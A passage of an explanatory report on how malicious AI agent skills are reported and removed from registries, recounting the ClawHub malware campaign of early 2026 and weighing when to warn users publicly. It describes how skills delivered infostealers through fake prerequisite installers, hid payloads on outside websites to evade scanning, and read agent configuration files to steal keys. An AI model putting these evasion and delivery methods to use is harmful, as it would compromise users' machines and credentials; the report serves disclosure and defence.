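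Vercel can delete its own listing of a malicious skill, but it has no authority over the repository that hosts the files. Once the listing is gone, fewer people will come across the skill, but anyone who has the address from a tutorial, a chat message or another index can still install it. Vercel could make its own tool refuse to install from addresses known to be malicious, though a user could still copy the folder by hand. Only the publisher or GitHub can delete the original files.

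This makes some reports of successful removal less reassuring. After Liu and colleagues reported the malicious skills they had confirmed on two registries that mostly index GitHub files, 93.6% were gone within 30 days. The removals ended the listings but did not necessarily delete the files. A finder who is told that a skill has been removed from an index should check whether the repository is still online and, if it is, report it to GitHub.

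ClawHub hosts the skills it lists, so hard deletion there removes both the listing and the files. The publisher may still keep the same files in a linked GitHub repository, and deleting a skill from any site does not remove installed copies.

### The official MCP Registry

The official MCP Registry lists MCP servers rather than skills, but it shows how little an index can do alone. The Model Context Protocol project, which runs the registry, stores descriptions of the servers and leaves others to scan their code. The registry is still in preview, and the project tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

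Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives two steps for reporting a malicious server. The finder first reports it to the site that hosts the package, such as npm or PyPI, and then opens an issue in the registry's GitHub repository with a title that begins "Abuse report:". This order is good because npm and PyPI can remove the code and the registry cannot. The issue is public, so the attacker can read it, but that matters less once the package is gone. The project gives no response time for either step.

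*The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, from the Model Context Protocol project, commits the registry to removing malware "regardless of intentions", so a finder does not have to show what the publisher intended. The registry will keep listing servers that merely have security vulnerabilities. The project's terms of service forbid publishers to submit malware, even in good faith or for research, so researchers may not test the registry's defences by planting it.

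When the maintainers remove a server, they change its status to "deleted" but normally leave its description readable through the registry's API. They erase the description only in extreme cases, such as when the text itself is unlawful. Other sites that copy the registry's data can use software to detect the "deleted" status and drop the entry too. The maintainers do not force them to do so, and a site that ignores the status will continue to list the server.

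Publishers cannot currently delete their own entries. A publisher who regains a hijacked account can publish a new version, but must ask the maintainers to take down the bad one.

### Anthropic's directories

Anthropic runs directories for skills, plugins and connectors. Its guide to connectors tells users to report security flaws and policy violations to the company's vulnerability disclosure program. This gives users a clear place to send reports, but the program's rules do not fit malicious skills well.

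Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers flaws in systems that Anthropic owns or controls. It excludes third-party systems, even those under an Anthropic domain. It asks finders not to tell a third party or the public about a flaw until Anthropic has given written notice. This is an ordinary embargo for a flaw in Anthropic's own website, but in the case of the invented invoice skill, it would keep the finder from telling GitHub and the payload host, which have to act quickly. The rule probably does not apply to the skill, because a third party's malware is not a flaw in Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could remove the doubt by providing a separate form for reporting malicious listings.

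Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports to the program within three business days, and it is the only one of the five services compared here to give such a time. The deadline doesn't cover removing a malicious skill, and PyPI's staff usually finish handling a malware report in less than three business days.

Anthropic considers reports about plugins. The company Pluto Security reported a flaw in Hookify, a plugin from Anthropic's official marketplace for Claude Code. Anthropic closed the report, saying the plugin was working as designed. The dispute was over a vulnerable plugin, so it is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic would remove a malicious one.

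Anthropic may remove any listing from its directory at any time and for any reason, including user complaints, under the directory's terms. Its directory policy bans hidden or encoded instructions. It also bans software that directs Claude to fetch instructions for its behaviour from outside sources, which would exclude ClawSwarm, the skill that ClawHub only flagged as suspicious.

Anthropic also handles vulnerable skills better than ClawHub in one respect. It requires developers to provide verified contact details, maintain a way to receive vulnerability reports, and investigate those reports with reasonable care.

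Removing a malicious connector from Anthropic's directory has limits too. The developer's server can keep running, and users can still connect to it by hand because they can add custom connectors that Anthropic has not verified. Anthropic's directory entry for a connector that scans skills for malware, *GoPlus AgentGuard* (2026), warns that Anthropic does not control which tools developers make available.

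### OpenAI's plugin directory

OpenAI distributes skills inside plugins, which can also connect to outside services. *Plugins in ChatGPT* explains how to install, share and disable plugins but gives no way to report one. OpenAI's separate guide to reporting content covers conversations, shared links, advertisements, forum posts and custom versions of ChatGPT, but not plugins. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* invites reports of flaws in OpenAI's own systems. Someone who finds a malicious plugin could try the general content reporting form or the security team, but wouldn't know whether either handles such reports.

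OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* forbid malware and let the company remove any app at any time, though developers may appeal. Developers must promptly tell OpenAI about vulnerabilities or breaches they discover in their own services, but the terms give outsiders no dedicated way to report a developer's malware.

If a skill in a plugin is malicious, OpenAI can withdraw the package that contains it. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* instructs developers to upload skills in a ZIP file, and any change to a skill requires a new upload and new checks. If the malicious part is an MCP server, OpenAI can stop ChatGPT from using it but cannot delete the server or any data it has collected, because the server stays on the developer's own host. OpenAI scans the server daily and can hold back changes to its tools that fail a check.

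Administrators of a company's ChatGPT workspace can disable a plugin without waiting for OpenAI. If they disable only the connected app and not the plugin itself, skills in the plugin that do not depend on the app may continue to work. Changes to the directory can take up to six hours to appear in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Publicity has sometimes served in place of a formal report. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* describes a case from an earlier generation of plugins. The plugin apparently created a public GitHub issue by accident during a user's conversation. The incident reached the front page of a popular technology forum, and OpenAI removed the plugin a few hours later. The timing suggests that the attention helped, but the blog's author had already written about a flaw in the same plugin, so OpenAI may have had other reasons to act.

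| Service | Route for a malicious listing | Stated response time | What removal leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | "Report skill" button | None | Any linked source repository |
| skills.sh | Vercel's coordinated disclosure process | None | The files on GitHub or another code host |
| Official MCP Registry | Package host, then a public GitHub issue | None | The description, marked "deleted", and the server's code |
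| Anthropic's directories | Vulnerability disclosure program | Acknowledgement within three business days | A connector's server, which users can add by hand |
| OpenAI's plugin directory | None specific to plugins | None | Any MCP server on the developer's host |

### National response teams

National response teams and coordinators such as CERT/CC usually cannot delete a skill or shut down a server themselves, but they can contact the companies that can, pass evidence between them and issue public warnings. For the invoice skill, this would help most if the company renting out the server ignored messages from a reporter it didn't know in another country, because the response team in the company's own country may know whom to call.

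When OpenAI's staff find flaws in other people's software, its preferred reporting channels include CERT/CC, CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency), vendors' security addresses and private reports on GitHub. It avoids public issue trackers by default. These preferences suit vulnerabilities, but reporting a malicious skill only to a response team such as CERT/CC adds a step before the skill can be removed. It makes more sense to report to the registry and hosts directly, copy the response team, and ask for its help with any company that does not reply.

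## The ClawHub malware campaign of January and February 2026

ClawHub had no button for reporting a malicious skill when this campaign's first uploads appeared on 27 January 2026. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, the software engineer Peter Steinberger released the OpenClaw agent in November 2025 as Clawdbot and renamed it Moltbot on 27 January, at Anthropic's request. He renamed it OpenClaw within days. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* points out that the name changes left attackers several names to impersonate.

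Around the same time, Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, showed that a skill's popularity on ClawHub could be faked. He published a skill with a backdoor and inflated its download count, which was possible because ClawHub's counter required no login and did not limit requests. ClawSouls, a blog from the makers of a competing scanner, reports that the count passed 4,000, that the skill became the most downloaded on the site, and that developers in seven countries ran it.

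OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) dates the campaign's first skill to 27 January, when an account called aslaep123 published polymarket-traiding-bot, a supposed trading tool for the prediction market Polymarket. The same account published three more skills over the next two days. The first public notice about the malicious skills appeared on 28 January, but the uploads continued.

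Mass uploads began on 31 January. Most came from one account, hightower6eu, which published the same few skills repeatedly under slightly different names. OpenSourceMalware, a community database of malicious software components, lists 28 copies of a skill called auto-updater, each with a different random ending to its name. The duplicates made the skill more likely to appear in searches, and deleting one copy left the others in place.

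### A required program that was malware

A typical skill in the campaign offered to summarize YouTube videos or track a cryptocurrency wallet. Its documentation looked professional and could run to 500 lines or more. A prerequisites section told the user to install a helper program before using the skill. The helper was the malware, and the skill did not need it to work.

Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive on GitHub, along with the password. Koi (2026), a software security company, explains that the password was meant to keep antivirus scanners from inspecting the contents. Mac users had to copy a command into the Terminal, an application for typing commands to the computer. The readable part of the command showed an official-looking web address, in some versions one belonging to Apple, while the encoded part downloaded and ran a program from the attackers' server.

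On Macs the program was an infostealer, malware that collects valuable data and sends it away. Koi identified it as Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer takes saved passwords, browser data, chat logs, the keys people use to log in to other machines, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. OpenSourceMalware thought the program was probably a new strain of a different family, NovaStealer. Victims have to replace the same credentials in either case.

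Security researchers call this technique ClickFix. The attacker persuades people to run the malicious command themselves, so there is no need to break in. *ClawHavoc*, a report from the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, argues that technically skilled people are good targets because they are used to installing extra components to make AI tools work. They also know how to open a terminal, which less experienced users might be unable to do.

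The trick also left scanners with little to find. VirusTotal is a service that checks files with many antivirus engines at once. Its *From Automation to Infection* (2026) examines a skill named Yahoo Finance that no engine flagged, because the package contained almost no code. VirusTotal concluded that "the malware is the workflow". The program at the end of the chain was easier to recognize, and 16 engines detected the Mac version.

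A few skills attacked users without a fake installer. Koi found two Polymarket tools that worked as advertised but had a hidden command about 180 lines into the code. An ordinary market search triggered the command, which gave the attacker a live connection to the machine. A weather skill called rankaj read the agent's configuration file, which can hold keys to paid AI services, and sent it to an outside address. Warning users not to paste commands into a terminal would not have helped against any of these three.

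### Two public reports on 1 February

Koi researcher Oren Yomtov used an OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, and checked the findings himself. On 1 February, Koi reported that it had found 341 malicious skills. Of these, 335 used nearly identical tactics, and Koi named that group ClawHavoc.

Koi gave ClawHub's security team the full list for removal and published it in its post, along with file hashes and server addresses. According to the post, the idea for the audit was two days old, so ClawHub had at most two days of private warning, and probably much less. The server behind the two Polymarket tools was still delivering the attack when Koi contacted it.

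OpenSourceMalware published its own report the same day and expanded it on 2 and 3 February. Its founder, Paul McCarty, had tried to reach ClawHub's administrators and Steinberger several times by email, Bluesky and Twitter. Steinberger eventually answered one of McCarty's tweets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* reports that he said he had too much to do to address the issue. ClawSouls paraphrases his initial response as advice to use judgment and be careful, and adds that he later deleted those posts, though screenshots survive.

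McCarty took the reply to mean that Steinberger's team would not remove the skills. In an April interview with the podcast Open Source Security (2026), he said he had gone back to Twitter just to have that conversation, and that he would have explained for free what npm and PyPI had got wrong. Steinberger's answer is a believable description of his week, but it also suggests that ClawHub had opened to the public with nobody assigned to remove malware.

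OpenSourceMalware's report names individual skills and links to their pages on ClawHub and in OpenClaw's public copy on GitHub. McCarty published the names and links while most of the skills were still in the GitHub copy, which other researchers might not have done. The ClawHub links were less dangerous than they might seem, because by the final update ClawHub had deleted three of the seven accounts on his list, including hightower6eu. Those three accounts had published 372 of the 386 skills he counted.

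### Removal and the reporting button

On 2 February a maintainer submitted a fix for removing skills in bulk. According to Antiy's timeline, a GitHub security advisory announced the next day that the relevant skills had been removed by hand. Some skills then reappeared. On 5 February Antiy found that most of the malicious skills were gone, but 60 from the account moonshine-100rze were still available, with 14,285 downloads in total.

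About six days passed between the first public notice and the advisory, whereas PyPI's staff usually need less than a day. The comparison is a little unfair because PyPI has had many years to build its procedures, but that did not reduce the risk to someone who installed a ClawHub skill on 1 February.

Steinberger also added the "Report skill" button. Under the original limits, which The Hacker News quotes, it took four reports to hide a skill, and each user was allowed 20 reports. These limits were poorly suited to stopping an attacker who published in bulk. Hiding the 354 skills that OpenSourceMalware attributed to hightower6eu would have taken 1,416 reports from at least 71 people. Banning the account was far quicker, but only ClawHub's staff could do that.

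ClawHub also began requiring publishers to have a GitHub account at least a week old, according to *OpenClaw’s AI ‘skill’ extensions are a security nightmare* (Roth, 2026). This slows down an attacker who loses an account and wants to return immediately, but does little against one who registers several accounts in advance.

### Scanning by VirusTotal

VirusTotal ended its post of 2 February by offering to build its scanning into ClawHub. Steinberger accepted five days later in a joint announcement with O'Reilly, who had become OpenClaw's lead security adviser, and VirusTotal's Bernardo Quintero. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* describes the partnership as a response to the attack.

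When someone publishes a skill, ClawHub bundles the files and computes a fingerprint of the bundle. If VirusTotal has already analyzed that exact bundle, ClawHub uses the existing verdict. Otherwise, ClawHub uploads the bundle to VirusTotal, and a language model reads SKILL.md and the files it refers to and summarizes what the skill does. ClawHub automatically approves skills with a benign verdict, keeps suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans all active skills daily.

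The language model is the important part, because an ordinary antivirus check had found nothing wrong with the Yahoo Finance skill, while VirusTotal's model had detected that the skill required users to download and run outside code. In its announcement, OpenClaw called the scans "not a silver bullet" and warned that a carefully written prompt injection could get through.

OpenClaw also promised a public threat model, a security roadmap, details of a code audit, and a formal process for security reports with defined response times. The response times mattered most to people like McCarty, who had sent several messages without knowing whether anyone would read them. ClawHub still has not set any for reports of malicious listings.

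### The fake OpenClaw website

Within days of the announcement, McCarty's team described 40 malicious skills that had passed the new scans. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* traces 37 of them to an account called thiagoruss0 and three to another called stveenli. The skills were disguised as tools for Telegram, web search, note-taking and other uses. Each included instructions to first install "OpenClawCLI" from a polished website, where it was presented as OpenClaw's official command-line tool.

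The command that installed the malware was on the website, so the skill that ClawHub's scanner checked contained only an ordinary-looking installation request. Flagging every such request would also flag the many legitimate skills that need another program to work. To distinguish malicious requests from legitimate ones, a scanner would have to follow the link and examine the linked content, and the attacker could still change the site after the scan.

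OpenSourceMalware presents the website as the attackers' adaptation to scanning, but the dates leave some doubt. Its screenshot of the site is from 7 February, the day of the announcement, so the attackers either reacted within hours or already had the site ready. Some of the January skills had also kept their commands on outside text-sharing pages. The attackers may have been improving a method that worked, and would have done so even without VirusTotal.

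OpenSourceMalware worked with Vercel, which hosted the website, to take it down. The site was offline by the morning of 9 February, Australian time, which broke the installation step in all 40 skills.

The command on the fake website fetched its program from the attackers' own server, at the same IP address that Koi and OpenSourceMalware had published on 1 February. Companies that had blocked that address were therefore protected from the new skills as well. But the attackers evidently still found the server usable nearly a week after two public reports had identified it, which suggests that nobody had persuaded its host to shut it down.

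### Why the counts differ

Koi judged 341 of the 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the time of its audit to be malicious, or about 12%. It counted 335 of them as part of the campaign. That count leaves out three skills with a fake "AuthTool", although their Mac version fetched its program from the same server as the rest. OpenSourceMalware includes those three in the same operation. Koi's subtotals by category add up to 345, so its figures of 341 and 335 may not be exact.

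OpenSourceMalware's 386 is higher partly because McCarty kept counting longer. VirusTotal had analyzed 314 skills from hightower6eu by 2 February and noted that the number was still growing, and OpenSourceMalware's final version lists 354. An independent scan produced 348 matches, between Koi's total and OpenSourceMalware's. All three counts probably cover much the same uploads at slightly different times.

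The text of OpenSourceMalware's report describes 386 skills as a second wave that followed 28 earlier ones, and Roth repeats the two numbers as separate groups. This seems to be a mistake, because the 386 in the report's table is the total for seven accounts, including aslaep123, whose four skills date from 27 to 29 January. Adding 28 to 386 would therefore count early skills twice. The table also appears to include everything the accounts published, since it lists two skills for danman60, one of which the report elsewhere marks as harmless.

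News reports and official warnings gave earlier counts of the malicious skills. Tom's Hardware reported 14, based on the first version of OpenSourceMalware's findings. By 4 February, ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, was warning of more than 230 in *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). A reader who saw all these counts in one week could easily have thought they described separate attacks.

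Antiy's count of 1,184 malicious packages is the largest figure in circulation. It covers ClawHub's historical repository up to 5 February, and most of the packages had already been removed. They came from 12 accounts, two of which supplied 1,067 (677 from hightower6eu and 390 from sakaen736jih). Antiy included skills that opened backdoors or stole files directly, as well as those with a fake prerequisite. Its count covers more than the group Koi called ClawHavoc.

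Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) nevertheless gives 1,184 as the number of skills released when ClawHavoc broke out in late January. Dividing that figure by the 3,498 skills that Antiy found on ClawHub after the clean-up would also be a mistake, because most of the 1,184 are no longer among them. The figure may be incomplete even as a historical total, since Antiy attributes 10 malicious skills to the account jordanprater, while OpenSourceMalware had counted 16.

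| Figure | Counted by | Up to | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 341 | Koi | 1 February | Malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, 335 of them in one campaign |
| 386 | OpenSourceMalware | 3 February | Skills from seven accounts, at least one of them apparently harmless |
| 1,184 | Antiy | 5 February | Malicious packages that had ever been on ClawHub, from 12 accounts |
| 824 | Koi | 16 February | Malicious skills found as ClawHub grew past 10,700 |

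*ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, reports a much lower number, 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556. The researchers judged skills against a general list of risks in language-model software, which may explain part of the gap. Timing may explain more of it, because a copy of the registry made before 31 January or after the bulk removals would have missed most of hightower6eu's uploads.

### What the disclosures changed

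The public reports probably sped up the removals. The notice of 28 January had no visible effect on the uploads, whereas the advisory announcing a clean-up came two days after Koi and OpenSourceMalware published their reports. But the mass uploads began only on 31 January, and hundreds of near-identical skills might have forced ClawHub to act even without the reports. The link between public reporting and the VirusTotal partnership is clearer, because VirusTotal made its offer in the same post that described the malware.

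Koi also released Clawdex, a skill that lets users check other skills against Koi's list before and after installation. This remedy was slightly awkward because it asked users to install another skill when they had just learned that skills could be malicious. By 16 February, Koi was finding fake security scanners among the new malware.

The attackers kept publishing malicious skills. Koi's total rose to 824 in those two weeks, but ClawHub grew so quickly that their share fell to just under 8%. In April, McCarty said that most of the older malicious skills were gone from ClawHub's website but that new ones kept arriving. His database then held almost 1,000. Unit 42 found skills that got past ClawHub's checks between February and May, including money-radar and letssendit.

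It is also unclear who was behind the uploads. McCarty attributes some of the ClawHub campaigns to North Korea. Antiy describes a financial motive, which would fit North Korean hackers and ordinary criminals equally well. It also says the relationships among the accounts need further study.

The number of victims is unknown. OpenSourceMalware reported almost 7,000 downloads of hightower6eu's skills, but O'Reilly had just shown that anyone could inflate ClawHub's download counter, and an attacker had good reason to do so. Even a genuine download does not mean that the user installed the fake prerequisite.

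## Whether to warn users before the skill is removed

Koi and OpenSourceMalware both named malicious skills on ClawHub while people could still install them. There are decent arguments for waiting instead, either until ClawHub had removed the skills or until someone had traced the whole operation.

Suppose the finder of the invented invoice skill has confirmed that it steals passwords and has reported it privately to ClawHub, GitHub and the companies that host the payload. People will keep installing it until somebody acts on those reports, and the finder has to decide whether to post a public warning in the meantime.

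### The case for each answer

The argument for warning users immediately is that the attacker already knows what the skill does, so silence mostly keeps the information from people who could act on it. Once warned, people about to install the skill can choose another, and those who recently installed it can change their passwords before the attacker uses them. Companies can block the attacker's server, which also protects them from any other skill that uses it.

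Waiting also depends on the registry acting, and ClawHub promises no response time. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills across seven registries and reported them all, but was still awaiting confirmation from the platforms when the paper was written. A finder who waits for the registry to answer before warning users may therefore wait indefinitely.

The case for waiting until removal is that a warning helps only the people who see it, and many users never read security blogs. Removal prevents all new installs from that registry. If staff can remove the skill within hours, few people will install it in the meantime, and the attacker won't know it has been discovered until it is gone.

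Waiting also gives researchers time to check their findings. The *MalSkills* scanner had flagged 620 skills, and two researchers who examined them by hand confirmed 400. If they had published the raw list, they would have accused the publishers of the other 220 skills on weak grounds. ClawSec's *Malicious AI Agent Skills Exposed* (2026), an automated scan by a small project, shows what such a list can look like. Its 98 "malicious" skills include one that teaches an agent to control a web browser and one that prepares a morning briefing from the user's reminders. The scan attached critical findings to both, but its descriptions of them mention nothing harmful.

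However, a skill removed from one place may still be available elsewhere. OpenSourceMalware found that when OpenClaw's staff removed a skill from ClawHub, they left it in the project's public GitHub copy, which many people clone. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) documents a similar gap for modules, the packages of the programming language Go. Versions of malicious modules often stayed available from Go's download proxy after their source code had disappeared from GitHub. In 390 cases, the researchers fetched the module after confirming that its source was gone. A finder who waits for removal before warning users should therefore decide in advance which copies have to be gone.

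The third position, waiting for a wider investigation, makes sense because attackers seldom publish just one skill. Snyk (2026) attributed more than 40 skills to one ClawHub account, zaycv. A finder who warns about the first skill lets the publisher abandon it and carry on with the rest. If investigators first trace the publisher's other skills, accounts and servers, the registry can ban every account at once and the hosting companies can act on the same day. Koi came close to this when it gave ClawHub everything it had found in a single list.

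Each day of investigation before removal leaves the whole set available, including skills that nobody has found yet. Koi's audit took two days at most. Most of the work can continue after removal, so a longer audit would be hard to justify unless the police were about to seize the server. PyPI's staff, for instance, quarantined the package aiocpa first and spent the next day analyzing it.

### How a warning can help the attacker

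A common objection to early warnings is that they "tip off" the attacker. That phrase covers several harms, which don't all justify the same delay.

After a warning, the attacker may move to a new name or server. Changing the name is easy, since a publisher can upload the same files again within minutes. Snyk's *Technical Report* notes that attackers republish the same malicious skill under new names and accounts, often uploading many at a time. Changing servers is harder, because the attacker has to rent a new one and then redirect every live skill, or the text-sharing page the skills rely on, to the new address. Programs already running on victims' machines may also keep contacting the old address.

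A warning may also prompt the attacker to destroy evidence by deleting the text-sharing page, closing accounts or wiping the server, which might hold the only record of whose passwords were stolen. The finder should already have copies of the skill and the page, but only the hosting company or the police can save the server's logs. This justifies delaying the warning by a few hours so the host can act, but not by weeks, especially as removing the skill would prompt the attacker to destroy the same evidence.

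Copycats could also learn an attack from the warning and try it themselves. In the ClawHub campaign they would have learned little, because anyone could read the fake prerequisite in a live listing. Guo and colleagues found that the payloads in their ClawHub sample had standard functions, such as stealing credentials, that were already common in malicious packages. Most of the sample also came from a few large campaigns, which would be unlikely if each public report had inspired many newcomers. However, accounts are easy to obtain, so what looks like one large campaign could include several imitators.

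Unit 42 describes a possible case of copying. On 17 May 2026, one account published two skills for users of the financial charting site TradingView. They used the same fake prerequisite, text-sharing page and encoded command as the January skills, but a different server and password stealer. Unit 42 does not establish whether the same people had returned or someone else had copied their method. The method had already been public for three and a half months, so another warning would hardly have helped a copier. A warning about a new scheme such as letssendit might help one more, but the finder can warn users off the skill without explaining how to build another.

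### A rough calculation

Delay costs victims, and so may alerting the attacker. A simple model helps in comparing the two.

Let λ be the number of new installs a day, and a the share of them that a warning would stop. Let N be the number of people who already have the skill, and c the share of them that a warning would save each day, for example because they delete the skill before running its fake installer. If removal takes d days, waiting for it costs

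d(aλ + cN)

victims. Warning early costs qM victims, where M is the number of people who would fall for a relaunched version and q is the amount by which an early warning raises the chance of a relaunch.

Suppose that 100 people install the skill each day and a warning would stop a fifth of them (λ = 100, a = 0.2), or 20 people a day. Suppose also that 1,000 people already have it and a warning would save 1% of them each day (N = 1,000, c = 0.01), or 10 more. Each day of waiting then adds 30 victims. If an early warning raises the chance of a relaunch by 30 percentage points, and a relaunch would claim 150 victims (q = 0.3, M = 150), the warning adds 45 victims on average. Waiting 1.5 days would add the same number.

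These numbers are invented. If staff remove the skill in six hours, waiting leads to 7.5 victims and an early warning leads to 45, so the finder should wait. If removal takes two weeks, waiting leads to 420 victims, more than nine times as many as warning. People who seem to disagree about principle may therefore just have in mind registries that remove skills at different speeds.

The value of q should include only the chance of a relaunch that an early warning adds to the chance after a quiet removal. It is easy to overestimate because removal also alerts the attacker. If the attacker would come back half the time after a quiet removal and 80% of the time after an early warning, q is 0.3. If the attacker would come back 90% of the time anyway, q is at most 0.1, and the break-even point falls to half a day.

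| Time until removal | Victims from waiting | Victims from warning early, q = 0.3 | Victims from warning early, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 7.5 | 45 | 15 |
| 12 hours | 15 | 45 | 15 |
| 1.5 days | 45 | 45 | 15 |
| 14 days | 420 | 45 | 15 |

A finder does not know in advance how long removal will take. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the registry removes the skill in six hours and a 20% chance that it takes two weeks. With q at 0.3, warning at once leads to 45 victims on average, and waiting until removal leads to 90. But the finder can also wait one day and then warn if the skill is still up. If the registry acts in six hours, this leads to 7.5 victims. Otherwise it leads to 75, with 30 from the day's delay and 45 from the warning. The average is 21, lower than under either other policy. Because most of the benefit of waiting comes in the first few hours, a one-day limit preserves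 it while avoiding nearly all of the danger of waiting indefinitely.

The model omits some factors that favour warning users early and others that favour waiting. The number of existing installs grows while the finder waits, which would add roughly 100 victims to the two-week figure. A warning might also prompt the registry to act sooner, or help users recognize the relaunched version. On the other hand, a password stealer usually finishes soon after it runs, so c may be close to zero for many existing users. If c is zero, the break-even point rises from 1.5 days to 2.25. If the skill keeps a connection open, or continues to steer the agent's advice as money-radar does, a warning could help existing users for much longer.

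### clawdhub1

In February 2026, Snyk warned users about a malicious skill that was still available. According to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, the company first found a malicious skill called clawhub on 2 February. Published by zaycv, it posed as ClawHub's official command-line tool and had 7,743 downloads. It disappeared from the marketplace on 3 February, and Snyk found a renamed version, clawdhub1, later that day. Snyk published its warning on 4 February, while clawdhub1 was still up with nearly 100 installations. Snyk told anyone who had followed zaycv's instructions in the previous 48 hours to assume that their machine was compromised.

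Snyk treats clawdhub1 as the attacker's return after the removal. If so, the attacker came back within a day, before Snyk had published anything about the skill. This fits a low q, because a quiet removal was enough to prompt the relaunch. But Koi and OpenSourceMalware had already gone public about the wider campaign, so the removal may not have been the attacker's only clue.

The second skill, clawdhub1, may instead have been online all along as a spare. Snyk's timeline gives the date Kudrinskii found it but not its upload date, and publishers in this campaign tended to keep many copies online at once. If it was a spare, the attacker had prepared for removal before anyone reported anything, and a warning would have changed even less.

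Despite the new name, the Mac version of clawdhub1 fetched its program from the same server, 91.92.242.30. That address had been public since 1 February, so blocking it still worked.

With about 100 new installs a day, about 100 existing ones, and the model's other values unchanged, waiting would have led to 21 victims a day. If q was 0.1, the break-even point was about 17 hours. Snyk published the day after finding the skill, which looks about right. But its timeline does not include a private report to ClawHub about clawdhub1, and sending one would have had no downside for Snyk.

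On 5 February Snyk published its wider audit, which gave the addresses of eight malicious skills that were still live, and called on ClawHub's maintainers to act. Two were from zaycv, under more variations of the ClawHub name. Three others were trading tools from aslaep123. OpenSourceMalware had named and linked to these three by 3 February, but aslaep123 had not renamed or withdrawn them, and ClawHub had not removed them. Early warnings in this campaign seem to have done less harm than their critics would expect, but also less good than Snyk and OpenSourceMalware must have hoped.

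### omnicogg

The skill omnicogg, which contained 22 megabytes of filler, is a better test of what happens when removal is slow. It was presented as a single tool for connecting an agent to Reddit, Spotify, GitHub and other services. Cohen (2026) warned about it for JFrog in *Anatomy of a Deception* on 6 March, when it had been on ClawHub for 19 days and had more than 5,000 downloads. The warning included the skill's name, its publisher, the full command and the server's address.

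In mid-May, about ten weeks later, Unit 42 found omnicogg still available for download. If JFrog had waited for its removal before warning users, it would have said nothing for all that time. Even a warning that stopped only a small share of installs would have outweighed the risk of a relaunch.

Cohen's article does not say whether JFrog had told ClawHub, and neither side seems to have clarified this publicly. The answer affects who deserves the blame. If JFrog sent a report, ClawHub's staff left a known password stealer online for more than two months. If it did not, the case shows that a blog post achieves little unless someone also reports the skill to the registry. OpenClaw deleted omnicogg after Unit 42 reported it, which is weak evidence that the staff would have acted on an earlier report.

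Daily downloads of the skill fell by a third or more after the warning. ClawSec's scan showed 8,670 downloads by 28 March, which works out at no more than about 170 a day since Cohen's article, compared with at least 260 a day before it. This fall may not be a reliable estimate of a, the share of installs that a warning stops.

The download counts cannot show that Cohen's warning caused the fall in downloads. VPNCentral's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts* describes how the security company Silverfort found a way to inflate the counts and used it to request more than 20,000 downloads for its own test skill. Silverfort told ClawHub on 16 March, and the OpenClaw team fixed the flaw in less than a day. If omnicogg's publisher had been faking downloads, the fix could have produced the same fall even if nobody had read the warning. Interest in the skill may also have faded on its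 own. λ and N are therefore unreliable, even though they are the easiest values in the model to look up.

OpenClaw's developers repaired their own website within a day, while omnicogg stayed up for months. Silverfort had sent the developers a specific report about code they controlled. In the article, Cohen asked readers to be careful but made no request of ClawHub.

Where a warning appears also affects how many people see it. Someone installing omnicogg in May would probably not have seen JFrog's blog, but may well have looked at the skill's own page. Unit 42's screenshot of the audit page shows an overall pass, although its text describes one check as still under review. In March the page had at least shown a medium-severity warning, so a careful user who checked ClawHub in May would have found more reassurance than one who checked before the skill was publicly known to be malware. If ClawHub's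 staff cannot decide at once whether to delete a skill, they could label it malicious or put it on hold in the meantime, and everyone who opened the page would see the warning.

omnicogg lasted unusually long. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, confirmed 627 malicious skills in a copy of ClawHub made in April, and could still identify only 23 of them there on 15 July. As with the skills that Liu and colleagues reported to two other registries, most malicious skills go eventually. Neither study shows how many went within hours, which is what a finder would need to know in order to estimate d.

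### The server that stayed up

Publishing a server's address doesn't always drive attackers to a new one. The address 91.92.242.30 was exposed in early February, yet omnicogg's publisher uploaded a skill that depended on it around 15 February. Help Net Security's *Fake troubleshooting tip on ClawHub leads to infostealer infection* (2026) reports that a week later someone was using the same server to infect users through comments under ClawHub's most popular skills, including those for Trello and Slack. The comments contained a "troubleshooting" command that installed a password stealer. Unit 42 found the server still active, and still serving new skills, more than three months after the first public reports.

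During those months, the attackers mostly changed how they reached people. They moved from skills to comments just after ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal, and the scans didn't cover comments. The move looks more like a response to the scanning than to the publication of an address, though the timing doesn't prove it. Some users and skill publishers posted warnings under the malicious comments while asking ClawHub to ban the account, and nobody seems to have suggested that they should have waited to warn people.

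This counts against a high value of q, at least for these attackers. Few of their likely victims would have had a blocklist, so the attackers could keep using an exposed server because it still worked. An attacker who targets large companies would have more reason to switch servers, because those companies do block published addresses. The two TradingView skills of 17 May used a new server, so someone had eventually decided that switching was worth the effort.

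The same history suggests that publicity alone does not end an attack. Publishing the address helped the people who blocked it, but protecting everyone else required shutting down the server.

### What research on software flaws can add

Economists have studied a version of this problem in software. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the "protected period", the time a vendor gets to release a patch before the flaw becomes public. In the model, the vendor usually takes longer than is best for society because much of the harm from delay falls on users. A body acting in the public interest can therefore benefit society by shortening this period.

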